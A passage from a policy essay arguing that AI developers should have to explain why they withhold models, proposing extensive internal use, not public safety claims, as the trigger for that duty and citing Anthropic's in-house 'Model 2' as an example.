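The objection holds for a duty that applies only to withholding. If justifying release is equally burdensome, *c* appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Developers currently face more paperwork when they release a model, including system cards, SB 53's summaries and the reports under the European code, so a modest duty to explain withholding would make the burdens more equal.

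Extensive internal use of a model would be a better trigger for the duty than a public safety claim. If the duty applied only to developers that cite safety in public, they could avoid it by giving no reason, and outsiders would know less than they do now, whereas a company cannot easily give up internal use. Under this trigger, Anthropic would have had to explain why it kept Model 2 in-house, even though it had not called that model too dangerous to sell. The explanation could be as short as the one it gave Axios, that the model was exploratory, and an auditor with access to its plans could check whether that was true.
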